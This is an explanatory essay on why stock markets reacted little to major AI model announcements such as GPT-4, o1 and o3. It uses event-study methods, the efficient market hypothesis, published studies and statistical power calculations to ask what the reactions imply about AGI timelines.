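# Muted stock-market reactions to major AI advances, and what they imply about AGI timelines

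## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI companies release new models several times a year, most of them slightly better than the last. A few are capability jumps, meaning that they do much better than their predecessors on hard tasks. Some researchers expect this progress to lead, within about a decade, to machines that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Such machines would have enormous effects on company profits, economic growth and interest rates, and investors who foresaw them could make a lot of money. Financial markets are therefore a natural place to check AI forecasts. But share prices moved little after several of the largest jumps, and it isn't obvious whether this is a reason to think that such machines are far off.

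### The o3 announcement and the day's market news

On Friday, December 20, 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented a model called o3 in a livestream. The stream started at 10:01am in San Francisco (Willison 2024, *Live blog*), about three hours before the New York stock market closed. A few minutes in, a guest from ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a test called ARC-AGI, joined to announce o3's score. The test consists of visual puzzles that people find easy. The solver sees a few example grids before and after some change and has to work out the rule.

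Language models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computing. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," ARC Prize wrote. At 3:44pm New York time, while the stock exchange was still open, Goldman (2024) asked whether this was artificial general intelligence in the *Fortune* article *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*.

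None of four reports on the stock market that day mentions OpenAI or o3. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, rose 1.1%, which AP's *Stock market today* (2024) credited to an inflation figure slightly lower than economists had expected. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Stocks rally after inflation data but close lower for the week* (2024) gave the same reason and added reassuring comments from Federal Reserve officials. NBC 6's *Dow closes nearly 500 points higher on cooler inflation data* (2024), a running log of the session, covered a disappointing obesity drug, a spinoff at FedEx and a 20% jump in an avocado producer's shares. Briefing.com's closing summary, *Stock Market Update* (2024), recorded a 3.1% gain for Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies use to train their models. Reuters' *OpenAI unveils 'o3' reasoning AI models in test phase* (2024) did cover the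 launch, but as a technology story about competition with Google.

This is weak evidence on its own. A reporter's explanation of a day's trading is partly guesswork, and traders may have been buying on the o3 news without telling anyone. The timing supports the reporters' explanation, though, because stocks had turned upward in the late morning, before the livestream began.

Two models that came before o3, GPT-4 and o1, are also relevant. GPT-4 is a general language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. That figure overstated GPT-4's performance. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a re-analysis by Martinez that put it at the 68th percentile of test takers in a July sitting, and below the median among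 qualified attorneys. OpenAI trained o1, from September 2024, to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard high-school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model, GPT-4o. It was also the first model to beat experts with PhDs on a set of difficult science questions, though OpenAI warned that this did not make it more capable than a PhD in every respect.

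### What a share price depends on

A share entitles its owner to a slice of a company's future profits, mostly in the form of dividends. A dollar that arrives later is worth less than a dollar today, because the buyer has to wait for it and might never get it. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for the waiting and the risk. The present value of a future payment is what it is worth now, after discounting, and in the standard theory the share price is the present value of all the dividends that investors expect:

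P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here D₁ is next year's expected dividend, D₂ is the expected dividend the year after, and r is the discount rate. At a rate of 8%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 today, and $100 due in thirty years is worth about $10. So an AI boom that investors expect in the 2050s adds much less to today's prices than an equally large one expected in the 2030s.

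If dividends grow at a steady rate g, the sum simplifies to P = D₁/(r − g). Take a company that will pay a dividend of $5 per share next year, with dividend growth of 3% and a discount rate of 8%. Its share is worth 5/0.05, or $100. If news about AI persuades investors that growth will be 3.5% instead, the price rises to about $111. But if the same news also raises the discount rate to 8.5%, the price stays at $100, and an observer who looked only at the share price would conclude that nothing had happened. This could happen with AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *AGI and the EMH* that the prospect of very fast growth would raise interest rates and could even lower share prices.

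### Abnormal returns and event windows

Nvidia's 3.1% gain on December 20 is a raw return, and nearly everything went up that day. To judge whether a particular piece of news moved a share, economists run an event study, the standard account of which is MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*. They estimate what the share would have returned anyway, given what the market did, and subtract it. What remains is the abnormal return:

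AR = R − (α + βRm)

R is the share's return on the day and Rm is the market's. The economist estimates α and β by fitting a straight line through the share's daily returns plotted against the market's over an earlier period. α is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat, and β is how many percent the share usually moves when the market moves 1%. *The Price of Permission* (2026), an event study from another area of finance, fits the line over the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. The 30-day gap keeps any run-up before the news from distorting the estimate of the share's normal return.

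Suppose a chipmaker has an α of 0.02% and a β of 1.5, and on the day of an AI launch the market rises 1.0% and the chipmaker's shares rise 2.1%. The line predicts a return of 0.02 + 1.5 × 1.0 = 1.52%, so the abnormal return is 2.1 − 1.52 = 0.58%. Some studies, such as *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), use a cruder method and just subtract the market's return. That would give 1.1% here, nearly twice as much, because it assumes the shares normally move one for one with the market even though their β is 1.5.

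Whether 0.58% is a lot depends on how much the share moves on ordinary days. If its abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% a day, 0.58% is well within the noise, and we can conclude only that the launch did not cause a large move.

The market model misses news that lifts all shares equally, and this limitation matters more for AI than for most news. If a launch convinced investors that the whole economy would grow faster, and every share rose by 1%, the market's return would include that 1%. The formula would subtract it, and a typical share would show an abnormal return of about zero. Abnormal returns pick up news that favours some companies over others, so researchers have to look for economy-wide effects in the market as a whole, where it is much harder to separate the effect of AI from those of inflation figures and the Federal Reserve.

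News also doesn't always reach prices within a single day, so researchers add up abnormal returns over an event window, the days around the announcement. The total is the cumulative abnormal return:

CAR(τ₁, τ₂) = the sum of AR over every trading day from τ₁ to τ₂

Day 0 is the day of the news. If the chipmaker's abnormal returns were 0.20% the day before, 0.58% on the day and −0.30% the day after, its CAR(−1, +1) is 0.48%. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses that window, along with (0, +1) and (0, +5), to study 29 releases of leading AI models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses a window that starts 15 days before each release.

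Starting the window early makes sense when news leaks, as it did with o3. Willison noted that a story in *The Information* had named the model the day before. But a longer window lets in more unrelated news. A window that opened two trading days before o3 was announced would include December 18, when the Federal Reserve signalled fewer interest-rate cuts and the Dow Jones index fell 1,100 points. The market model removes the average effect of such a shock, but some shares are more sensitive to interest rates than their β suggests.

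Choosing day 0 can matter even more. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* follows the usual rule, which assigns news before the close to that day and later news to the next trading day. By that rule, o3's day 0 is December 20. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* lists o3 under April 16, 2025, when OpenAI released it to the public, so its window opens more than three months after the scores came out. The released model also differed from the version that ARC Prize had tested. o1 has a similar problem because it had a preview in September 2024 and a full release in December. If a study finds no reaction on the later date, the reason may only be that investors already knew the news.

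### Efficient markets and surprise

All of this assumes that prices respond to news quickly and sensibly. MacKinlay writes that the method works "given rationality in the marketplace". This assumption is called the efficient market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in 1970. Under this hypothesis, prices reflect the available information. BSI Economics' *2013 Nobel Prize* explains that it has three forms, which differ in strength according to which information prices are assumed to reflect.

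- The weak form covers past prices. Nobody can reliably beat the market by studying the chart of Nvidia's share price.
- The semi-strong form covers all public information. By the time an ordinary investor has read about o3's score, the price has already adjusted.
- The strong form covers private information too. Even an OpenAI employee who had known the score for weeks could not have profited by trading on it.

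Few people defend the strong form, because prices often jump when inside information comes out, which would not happen if they already reflected it. Arguments about AI and markets normally rely on the semi-strong form.

If that form holds, expected news doesn't move the share price when it arrives. Suppose a share will be worth $110 if a new model turns out well and $100 if it doesn't, and investors think success is 80% likely. Setting risk aside, they will pay $108. Success then raises the price by $2, or 1.9%, while failure would lower it by $8, or 7.4%. The successful launch produces only a small rise because the price already included most of the gain. The price moves in response to the difference between what the announcement showed and what investors expected just before it.

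Only investors' own surprise matters here. ARC Prize called o3's result "surprising", and Goldman noted that only a month earlier people in the field were worried that AI progress was facing serious hurdles. Neither observation establishes what Nvidia shareholders expected on the morning of December 20.

A large abnormal return would not settle the matter by itself either. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* points out that abnormal returns only describe how far a price departed from a statistical benchmark. To say that the launch caused the departure, one also has to rule out other news about the company at the same time.

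### AGI and transformative AI

AGI is better defined as an AI system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Goldman described it as AI that performs at least as well as humans "at certain tasks", which is too loose to be useful because it includes a pocket calculator that does arithmetic. People can still dispute what "most" covers in the first definition, but it excludes o3, which still failed some very easy puzzles. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, said he didn't think o3 was AGI.

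Transformative AI is AI that greatly and lastingly changes living standards or threatens human survival. Chow and colleagues use the term for technology that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

AGI and economic transformation could arrive years apart. A system might match people at most intellectual work but cost too much to run, or regulators might keep it out of the industries where it would matter. o3 shows that a capable system can be too expensive to be useful. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one of its puzzles, while its revised estimates put o3's cost per puzzle at $26 in the cheaper setting and $4,560 in the expensive one. Conversely, a system that was very bad at many human jobs but excellent at scientific research might transform the economy without being AGI.

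Investors' returns depend on AI's economic effects, so prices are most directly evidence about transformative AI. Inferring a date for AGI from prices requires a further assumption about how quickly transformative AI would follow AGI.

### Three explanations, and two things a price can show

A capability jump might leave share prices almost unchanged for several reasons. Investors may have expected an advance of roughly that size, so the gains were already priced in. A real advance may have meant little for the profits of publicly traded companies, which did not include OpenAI. Or investors may have doubted that AI would transform the economy, however well it did on tests.

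A share's move on launch day reflects a change in investors' beliefs, while its price level reflects the beliefs themselves, so a quiet launch day doesn't show that investors think transformative AI is unlikely. Suppose a share would be worth $200 if transformative AI is coming and $100 if it isn't. Investors who put the chance at 30% will pay $130. If a launch moves them to 32%, the price rises to $132, a gain of 1.5%. If a more sceptical group moves from 2% to 4%, their price rises from $102 to $104, a larger gain of 2.0%. If neither group learns anything new from the launch, neither price moves, even though the first group thinks transformative AI is fifteen times as likely as the second group does.

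The level is harder to interpret in practice than in this example, because nobody knows the real values that the $100 and the $200 stand for. Chow and colleagues therefore studied long-term interest rates at the end of 2022, because they thought a belief in transformative AI would be easier to see there. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) instead studied how bond yields changed around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Investors could have thought transformative AI unlikely in 2022 and still have raised their estimate after each good release since, so low interest rates in the first study would not contradict a clear reaction in the second.

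## How small the reactions to GPT-4, o1 and o3 were

Calling the market's reaction to these models muted can mean three things. The reaction may be statistically indistinguishable from zero, meaning share prices often move that much on days with no AI news. It may be small in percentage terms. Or it may be small compared with what people claimed about the model.

A reaction can be muted in one of these senses and not in another. A 1% rise in Nvidia's shares is hard to tell apart from an ordinary day's fluctuation, but Fortune (2025) calls Nvidia a trillion-dollar company, and at that value a 1% rise adds $10 billion. A 5% rise would be a large one-day gain for any big company, but tiny as a response to news that machines would soon do most intellectual work.

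### What happened on the four days

The market moved on each launch day. The table gives both dates for o3 and the preview date for o1.

| Event | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Nvidia and Microsoft | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | +1.68% | +2.14% | – | Bank shares rebound after two large failures; inflation as expected |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | +0.75% | +1.0% | Nvidia +1.9%, Microsoft +0.9% | Few surprises in economic data; talk of a larger interest-rate cut |
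| o3 announcement, December 20, 2024 | +1.1% | +1.0% | Nvidia +3.1% | Inflation slightly below forecast; rebound from the Federal Reserve meeting two days earlier |
| o3 release, April 16, 2025 | −2.2% | −3.1% | Nvidia −6.9% | US limits on chip exports to China; tariffs; a gloomy Federal Reserve speech |

The Nasdaq Composite covers every share listed on the Nasdaq exchange. The better-known Nasdaq 100 covers only the largest non-financial companies listed there, and the two indices usually move closely together.

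GPT-4 came out in the middle of a banking crisis. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had just collapsed, and Bloomberg's *U.S. stocks gain despite market jitters; bonds fall* (2023) called these the biggest American bank failures since the financial crisis. On Monday, March 13, investors fled from bank shares into government bonds. On Tuesday, when GPT-4 launched, Fortune (2023) reported that some of the most extreme moves were reversing. Culp (2023), in *REFILE-US STOCKS-Wall Street ends green as inflation cools, bank jitters ebb*, attributed the day's gains to this reversal and to inflation that was largely on target. The KBW Bank Index, which tracks large American banks, rose 3.2%, more than the technology-heavy Nasdaq. Meta also did well, because it was planning more layoffs.

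If GPT-4 had added half a percentage point to the S&P 500's 1.68% gain that day, nobody could have separated it from the effects of everything else going on. Treasury yields also rose sharply on March 14, but a researcher could easily mistake the effect of a fading bank panic for a sign that GPT-4 had raised expectations of growth.

Of the four days, the day of o1-preview's release had the least other market-moving news. Reports on layoffs and inflation held few surprises and Treasury yields were fairly steady, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 9/12/2024* (2024). Traders did see slightly higher odds of a half-point interest-rate cut after a *Wall Street Journal* story, as Swissinfo's *Stocks Up as This Week's Rally Tops $1.3 Trillion* noted. The S&P 500 gained 0.75%.

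Zacks' *Stock Market News for Sep 13, 2024* (2024) reports that Microsoft rose 0.9% that day and Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 2.3%. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and Google one of its main rivals, so traders who thought o1 had put OpenAI further ahead should have bought Microsoft and perhaps sold Alphabet. Alphabet rose more than Microsoft instead, probably because traders were focused on other things.

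Nvidia's 1.9% gain on launch day was small compared with its gains earlier that week. Its shares had jumped 8.1% the day before o1-preview appeared, AP reported, and by Thursday's close, on launch day, they were nearly 16% above the previous Friday's close. By midday on the day after the launch, they had slipped 0.1% while the S&P 500 had gained another 0.7%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. Nvidia therefore beat the index by about 1.2 percentage points on launch day and trailed it by about 0.8 the next morning, for a net gain of about 0.4 points. Some traders may have bought earlier in the week because they knew a new model was coming, and this comparison would not capture those purchases.

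Reuters' *Wall Street turns higher as cooling inflation eases rate-cut fears* (2024) described the market's rise on the Friday of the o3 announcement as a recovery from the Federal Reserve's forecast, two days earlier, of only two interest-rate cuts for 2025. Inflation was 2.4%, below the 2.5% economists expected, and Treasury yields had fallen from the high they reached the day before.

The breakdown by industry fits this account. According to *Stock Market Update*, real estate led with a gain of 1.8%, utilities and information technology each rose 1.5%, and financial companies rose 1.4%. Real estate companies tend to borrow heavily, so they benefit when interest rates fall, and they would be unlikely to lead a rally about AI. The above-average trading volume isn't evidence of excitement about o3 either, because a large batch of options and futures expired that day, as happens every quarter.

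The hours after the announcement are more informative than the day as a whole. OpenAI's livestream began just after 1pm in New York. At 3:35pm, *Stock Market Update* reported that the market had "slowly moved lower in the afternoon", with the S&P 500 up 59.6 points for the day. It closed up 63.8 points, less than a tenth of a percent above its 3:35pm level. So the index fell slightly in the two and a half hours after o3's scores came out and recovered some of that loss in the last 25 minutes. If many traders had concluded that the whole economy would soon grow faster, the index should have risen during that time.

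There was no obvious delayed reaction in the following week. Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2024) credits Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and Broadcom with helping the technology sector gain 1.0% on Christmas Eve, but consumer companies rose 2.6% that day, thanks to Tesla and Amazon. On Thursday the major indices mostly stayed near their previous closing levels. However, trading is thin over Christmas, and a reaction spread over January would be almost impossible to separate from the effects of other events.

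When OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025, the market was already in turmoil over tariffs. Nvidia had warned that new limits on exporting its H20 chip to China would cost it up to $5.5 billion. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the S&P 500 was down 3.3% at one point. Selling picked up in the afternoon after Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said he did not expect progress that year on the bank's inflation and employment goals.

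AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor, issued a similar warning about China, for $800 million, and its shares fell 7.4%, compared with 6.9% for Nvidia, according to *Stock Market Update*. The export limits hit both companies, so a strong reaction to o3 that was specific to Nvidia should have produced a larger gap between the two declines. The comparison is crude, because o3 would probably have affected AMD as well, and because the two companies didn't depend on China to the same degree.

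The episode does show that Nvidia's shares can move a lot in a day when news directly affects its sales. A 6.9% fall in a company worth at least a trillion dollars is a loss of at least $69 billion, more than twelve times the charge Nvidia announced. Investors evidently thought the export limits would reduce its sales well beyond that quarter.

### How much is left for the models

Suppose, as a round number for illustration, that Nvidia's β was 2 and its α zero. The abnormal returns on the two quieter days are then:

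- o1-preview: 1.9 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.4%
- o3 announcement: 3.1 − 2 × 1.1 = 0.9%

With a β of 1 they would be about 1.2% and 2.0%. None of these figures stands out for a share that had gained 8.1% on a single day in September. Nvidia's reactions to o1-preview and to the o3 announcement were therefore muted in the first sense. There was too much other news on the days GPT-4 launched and o3 was released to judge whether the reactions to them were muted.

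This rules out only a large effect. The share price's ordinary movement could easily mask a real effect of 1% or 2% in either direction.

The part of the returns that might be due to AI was also small in percent. The raw returns were not small, and anyone who looked up the S&P 500 for March 14, 2023, without knowing about the banks might conclude that investors were enthusiastic about GPT-4.

The claim that the reactions were small is strongest when we compare them with what people were saying about the models. On December 20, 2024, a tenth of a point in one month's inflation data and a Federal Reserve official's remark that interest rates would "come down a fair bit more" appear to have affected the S&P 500 more than o3, which some people were discussing as possible AGI. Whether this is strange depends on how much investors had expected beforehand and how much a model like o3 was worth to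 the companies in the index.

No published study appears to isolate the stock market's reaction to o1 or o3. Researchers have instead pooled many releases, which reduces the noise but gives only an average. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* includes an April 2025 entry for o3, but it is little help because the 15 days before it include trading that the Associated Press called historic and chaotic, and any figure from that window would mostly reflect the market's reaction to tariffs.

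### Studies that did find reactions

*Market Dynamics in Response to AI Breakthroughs* (Kodali and Gao, 2024) reports large stock-market reactions to three OpenAI releases. For 20 leading AI-related companies, the returns were 3.94% around the release of ChatGPT, 6.66% around GPT-4 and 4.55% around GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The t-statistics were 3.07, 5.98 and 4.47, respectively. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and economists usually treat anything above about 2 as unlikely to be chance.

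A 6.66% return for GPT-4 would contradict the idea that its launch was a non-event, at least for AI companies. But Kodali and Gao's abstract doesn't give the length of the event window, how they picked the 20 companies, or whether they subtracted the market's return. Any of these could change the result a lot.

Adjusting for the market matters most for GPT-4. On March 14, 2023, a share with a β of 1.5 would have risen about 2.5% from the general rebound alone. If 6.66% is an unadjusted return for that one day, only about 4 percentage points are left to explain. If the return covers a longer window, that window includes more of the banking crisis.

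The choice of companies may also have favoured a positive result. The companies considered AI leaders in 2024 were often those whose shares had done well since ChatGPT came out, so a sample chosen afterwards is more likely to show gains around AI releases. A fair test would use a list of AI companies drawn up before each release.

There may be a problem with the t-statistics as well. AI shares tend to rise and fall together, so 20 of them carry much less information than 20 unrelated shares would. If each share's return has a standard deviation of s, and each pair of shares has a correlation of ρ, then the standard error of the average over n shares is

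SE = s × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

With 20 shares, this is 0.22s if there is no correlation and 0.58s, about 2.6 times as large, if the correlation is 0.3. If Kodali and Gao treated the 20 returns as independent, correcting for a correlation of 0.3 would cut their t-statistics to about 1.2 for ChatGPT, 2.3 for GPT-4 and 1.7 for GPT-4o. Only the GPT-4 result would still be significant at the usual 5% level. They may have corrected for this already, in which case the original figures stand. The study gives reason to suspect that AI companies gained around GPT-4's release, but it isn't good evidence of how much.

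A more careful approach is to compare firms that AI affects strongly with firms that it affects weakly, on the same days. Bank failures and inflation figures move both groups, so much of their effect cancels out. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) did this for the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 in *Generative AI and Firm Values*. They had an AI model judge which job tasks generative AI could help with or take over, then used these scores to calculate how exposed each occupation was and, from that, how exposed each firm's workforce was. After the launch, shares of the more exposed firms gained about 5% relative to shares of the less exposed firms. The gap grew by about 0.4% a day, and at that rate it would reach 5% in two to three weeks.

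The exposed firms here are those whose employees do work that ChatGPT might do, and most are not AI companies. The effect on them was separate from the effect on companies that sell AI products, and it was stronger for firms that owned valuable data. Investors most likely expected the exposed firms to save on labour or make it more productive.

ChatGPT's launch is weak evidence of how investors react to capability jumps, though, because ChatGPT initially ran on GPT-3.5, which GPT-4 later clearly beat. The launch gave the general public access to a language model, which was arguably bigger news to investors than any test score. OpenAI announced o3 with remarkable scores but no product that the public could use. Perhaps investors respond more to products than to scores, but two cases aren't enough to establish that.

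Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than less exposed firms. The ban makes a good test because it took the technology away from one country's firms at a time no AI company had chosen. Still, 9% is a surprisingly large effect for the loss of a chatbot that had existed for four months. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or that wider restrictions would follow, and in a market as small as Italy's, unrelated news about a few firms could account for part of the gap.

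Taiwan's factories make much of the world's AI hardware, so its stock market may also react to AI advances. Chou, Chen and He (2026), in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, compared Taiwanese "AI concept stocks", which brokers and financial websites group together as AI investments, with the stocks of similar companies that lack the label. The AI concept stocks consistently did better after OpenAI's announcements, and the gap grew as the event window got longer.

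A widening gap could mean that investors took days to work out what the news was worth, but it would also appear if AI shares were rising steadily for other reasons. If one group gains 0.1% a day on the other all year, it will lead by 0.5% after any five days and by 1% after any ten, whether or not OpenAI announces anything. Chou and colleagues also found that reactions depended on how widely brokers and websites recognised a share as an AI stock. This suggests that when OpenAI was in the news, some investors bought shares because they were known as AI stocks, without forming a view of how the new model would affect the company's profits.

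Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski address the problem of a steady rise in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They measure exposure with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 language models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. Each week they combine the growth in text processed, money spent and active users into a single number. They check how each share's return has moved with that number over the past 13 weeks, after allowing for the market. Shares that tend to rise when AI use grows quickly have a high AI beta. Before each model release, they sort shares into five groups by AI beta and follow the gap between the top and bottom groups.

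Across 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the top group beat the bottom group by 1.7% between the day of the release and five trading days later. If releases made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The gap shrinks to 0.9% after adjusting for characteristics known to go with higher or lower returns, such as a company's size, profitability and recent share performance. This smaller gap is only suggestive, because it is significant only at the 10% level. The response to 36 releases by other companies was weaker.

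The steady rise is real but too small to explain the whole gap. In weeks when none of the five leading companies released a model, the top group still beat the bottom group by 0.34%. At that rate, the gap would grow by about 0.4% over the six trading days of the window, but it grew by 1.7% around releases. Borri and colleagues therefore have reasonable evidence that the gap widens faster when a leading company releases a model. However, when measured from five days before the release, the gap reached about 3.5%, so roughly half of it had opened before the model was out.

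Their measure of exposure ranks some firms oddly. AppLovin, an advertising software company, has the highest AI beta in the S&P 500, and the travel company Expedia is also near the top. AMD, which sells AI chips, is among the lowest. Each estimate uses only 13 weekly returns, so many firms must be in the wrong group. Misplaced firms make the two groups more alike, which would normally make the gap look smaller than it is, so these errors aren't a good reason to dismiss the result.

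Coincidence is a more serious worry with only 29 releases. The drug company Moderna has the lowest average AI beta in the S&P 500. Its stock slumped on the day o1-preview was released because the company was cutting its research plans, ABC News reported. One company has little weight in a group of hundreds, but a bad week for drug companies in general could widen the gap for reasons unrelated to AI. The data also start in January 2024, too late to include GPT-4.

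The broad indices and the largest companies therefore seem to have moved little when these models appeared, though other news on those days makes it hard to be sure. A gap did open between the returns of exposed and unexposed firms, which is compatible with a flat index. Suppose the most exposed fifth of the market, by value, gains 0.85% after a release, the least exposed fifth loses 0.85%, and the rest doesn't change. The gap is 1.7%, but the index hasn't moved. Even if the whole gap came from gains among the most exposed firms, the index would rise by only 0.34%, too little to notice on any of the four days in the table. Investors could produce either pattern if they expected AI to shift profits from some companies to others, even if they didn't expect the economy as a whole to grow any faster.

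## How large a reaction should have been expected

Calling a reaction too small requires an estimate of how large it should have been. A 1% rise in Nvidia's shares in response to o1, for example, would be puzzling if the expected rise was 20%. A simple model of the share price provides such an estimate.

### The expected move

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a share worth $100 or $200, that investors consider only two futures. In one, AGI arrives soon, say within ten years, and a share in some company is worth V₁ today. In the other it doesn't, and the share is worth V₀. Both are present values, so they already include whatever AGI would do to the discount rate. If investors put the probability of the first future at p, then, setting risk aside, they will pay

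P = pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀

If a launch raises p by Δp, the new price is (p + Δp)V₁ + (1 − p − Δp)V₀. Subtracting the old price leaves

ΔP = Δp(V₁ − V₀)

and dividing by P gives the percentage return.

If a chipmaker has V₁ = 3 and V₀ = 1, a launch that raises p from 10% to 12% raises its price from 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.20 to 0.12 × 3 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.24, or 3.3%. For a broad index V₁ is probably lower, because most companies don't sell chips to AI developers and some would lose business to AI. With V₁ = 1.5 and V₀ still 1, the same launch raises the index from 1.05 to 1.06, or about 1%.

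These values are only illustrations, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Share | V₁ | p before and after | Price before and after | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | 3 | 10% → 12% | 1.20 → 1.24 | +3.3% |
| Broad index | 1.5 | 10% → 12% | 1.05 → 1.06 | +1.0% |
| Chipmaker | 10 | 10% → 12% | 1.90 → 2.08 | +9.5% |
| Chipmaker | 21 | 10% → 10.5% | 3.00 → 3.10 | +3.3% |
| Chipmaker | 3 | 10% → 50% | 1.20 → 2.00 | +67% |
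| Broad index | 1.5 | 10% → 50% | 1.05 → 1.25 | +19% |

A 67% rise in Nvidia or a 19% rise in the S&P 500 would have been obvious. So investors did not go from thinking AGI unlikely to thinking it an even bet on any of the launch days, unless AGI would add very little to the value of these companies. Smaller changes in belief are much harder to rule out. A return of 3.3% could reflect a two-point rise in the probability of AGI, or only a half-point rise if investors think AGI would make the company 21 times as valuable.

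Another assumption in the model is that the launch changes only p. The launch might also have raised V₁ for chipmakers, because o3 used a great deal of computing to get its best scores, or raised V₀ by making ordinary AI products more useful. Either effect would add to the expected move.

The same formula has worked well for elections, where betting markets supply Δp. In *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011) studied the 2004 American presidential election. Leaked exit polls that afternoon suggested that John Kerry would win, and between 3pm and 5pm George W. Bush's chances on a betting site fell by about 30 percentage points while the S&P 500 fell by about 0.7%. Dividing 0.7% by 0.30 gives 2.3%, the implied difference between the index's value under Bush and under Kerry. That night, as the votes came in, Bush's chances rose by 65 points and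 the index rose by 1.3%, which implies a difference of 2.0%. The two estimates are close even though the news went in opposite directions.

A 30-point change in a candidate's chance of becoming president therefore moved the market by less than 1%. AGI should affect company values much more than an election does, but one model launch should change the probability of AGI by much less than 30 points. An analyst of AI launches usually has to guess both the size of AGI's effect and the change in its probability.

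### Ordinary noise on a single day

Suppose the standard deviation of daily returns is roughly 2.5% for a large chipmaker and 1% for a broad index. The expected moves are then about 1.3 standard deviations for the chipmaker and one for the index. If returns follow a bell curve, the chipmaker gains 3.3% or more on about one ordinary day in eleven, and the index gains at least its expected amount on about one in six, so someone looking at a price chart without dates couldn't pick out the launch.

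Noise can also hide the effect completely. Even if a launch adds 3.3% to the chipmaker's shares, they will close lower about one time in eleven, because other news pushes them down by more than that.

A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. At the usual 5% level, the chipmaker's shares have to move by 1.96 × 2.5 = 4.9% in either direction for the move to count as significant. If the true effect is 3.3%, this happens about 27% of the time. For the index, the power is about 16%. A researcher who studied one launch would therefore usually report no significant reaction, even though the launch had moved prices.

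Courts face the same problem when experts use event studies to test whether a fraud affected a company's share price. Fisch (2016) warns that these tests have very low power at the usual 95% standard, so experts will fail to find a significant effect in a substantial number of cases where fraud occurred.

### Averaging over many launches

Averaging over many launches reduces the noise. If the returns on n launch days are independent and each has a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is s/√n. With 30 launches, this is 2.5/√30 = 0.46% for the chipmaker and 0.18% for the index. An effect of 3.3% is more than seven times the chipmaker's standard error. In theory, a study of 30 launches would almost certainly detect effects of this size.

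But this calculation assumes that the whole reaction happens in one day, and a wider window adds noise. Over the six trading days that Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski used, the chipmaker's noise is 2.5% × √6 = 6.1%, and the standard error over 30 launches rises to 1.1%.

The choice of window can reverse the sign of an estimate. For the 2004 election, Snowberg and colleagues tried nine windows that a researcher without betting data might plausibly have chosen. The estimated effect of a Bush victory ranged from −1.5% to +2.6%, and none of the estimates was statistically significant. For the 2006 congressional elections, a researcher using a window that covered election night would have estimated that the Democrats' capture of the House lowered the S&P 500 by more than 2%. Extending the window to include Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's resignation would have changed the estimate to a gain of more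 than 2%. Using betting data, Snowberg and colleagues found no detectable effect of the House result.

A further problem is that AI launches bunch together. Andrews and Farboodi's 30 releases fall between November 2022 and December 2025, a period of about 780 trading days. If they were spread at random, about half would have another launch within ten trading days. Companies often time releases to answer each other, which probably increases the overlap. Two six-day windows that share three days have half their noise in common, so together they provide less information than two separate windows.

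Launches also differ in how much they surprise investors. If only ten of the 30 raise p by two points and the others leave it unchanged, the average effect on the chipmaker falls from 3.3% to 1.1%. The next table adds these problems one at a time. It assumes, as a guess, that overlaps leave the equivalent of 15 independent launches.

| Study of the chipmaker | Average effect | Standard error | Chance of a significant result |
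|---|---|---|---|
| One launch, one day | 3.3% | 2.5% | 27% |
| 30 launches, one day each | 3.3% | 0.46% | over 99% |
| 30 launches, six days each | 3.3% | 1.1% | 85% |
| The same, with overlaps | 3.3% | 1.6% | 56% |
| The same, with only ten surprises | 1.1% | 1.6% | 11% |

The study in the last row has less power than a study of one launch that did surprise investors. A researcher who knew which ten launches were surprising would have much more power by studying only those. Snowberg and colleagues found that measuring surprise badly had pushed an earlier estimate of the stock market's reaction to elections towards zero. The earlier study treated every race from 1928 to 1996 as a coin toss and found that the market rose 1.3% on a Republican victory, with a standard error of 0.9%, which is not statistically significant. When Snowberg and colleagues used historical betting odds to measure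 how surprising each result was, the estimate rose to a significant 3.0%, with a standard error of 1.2%.

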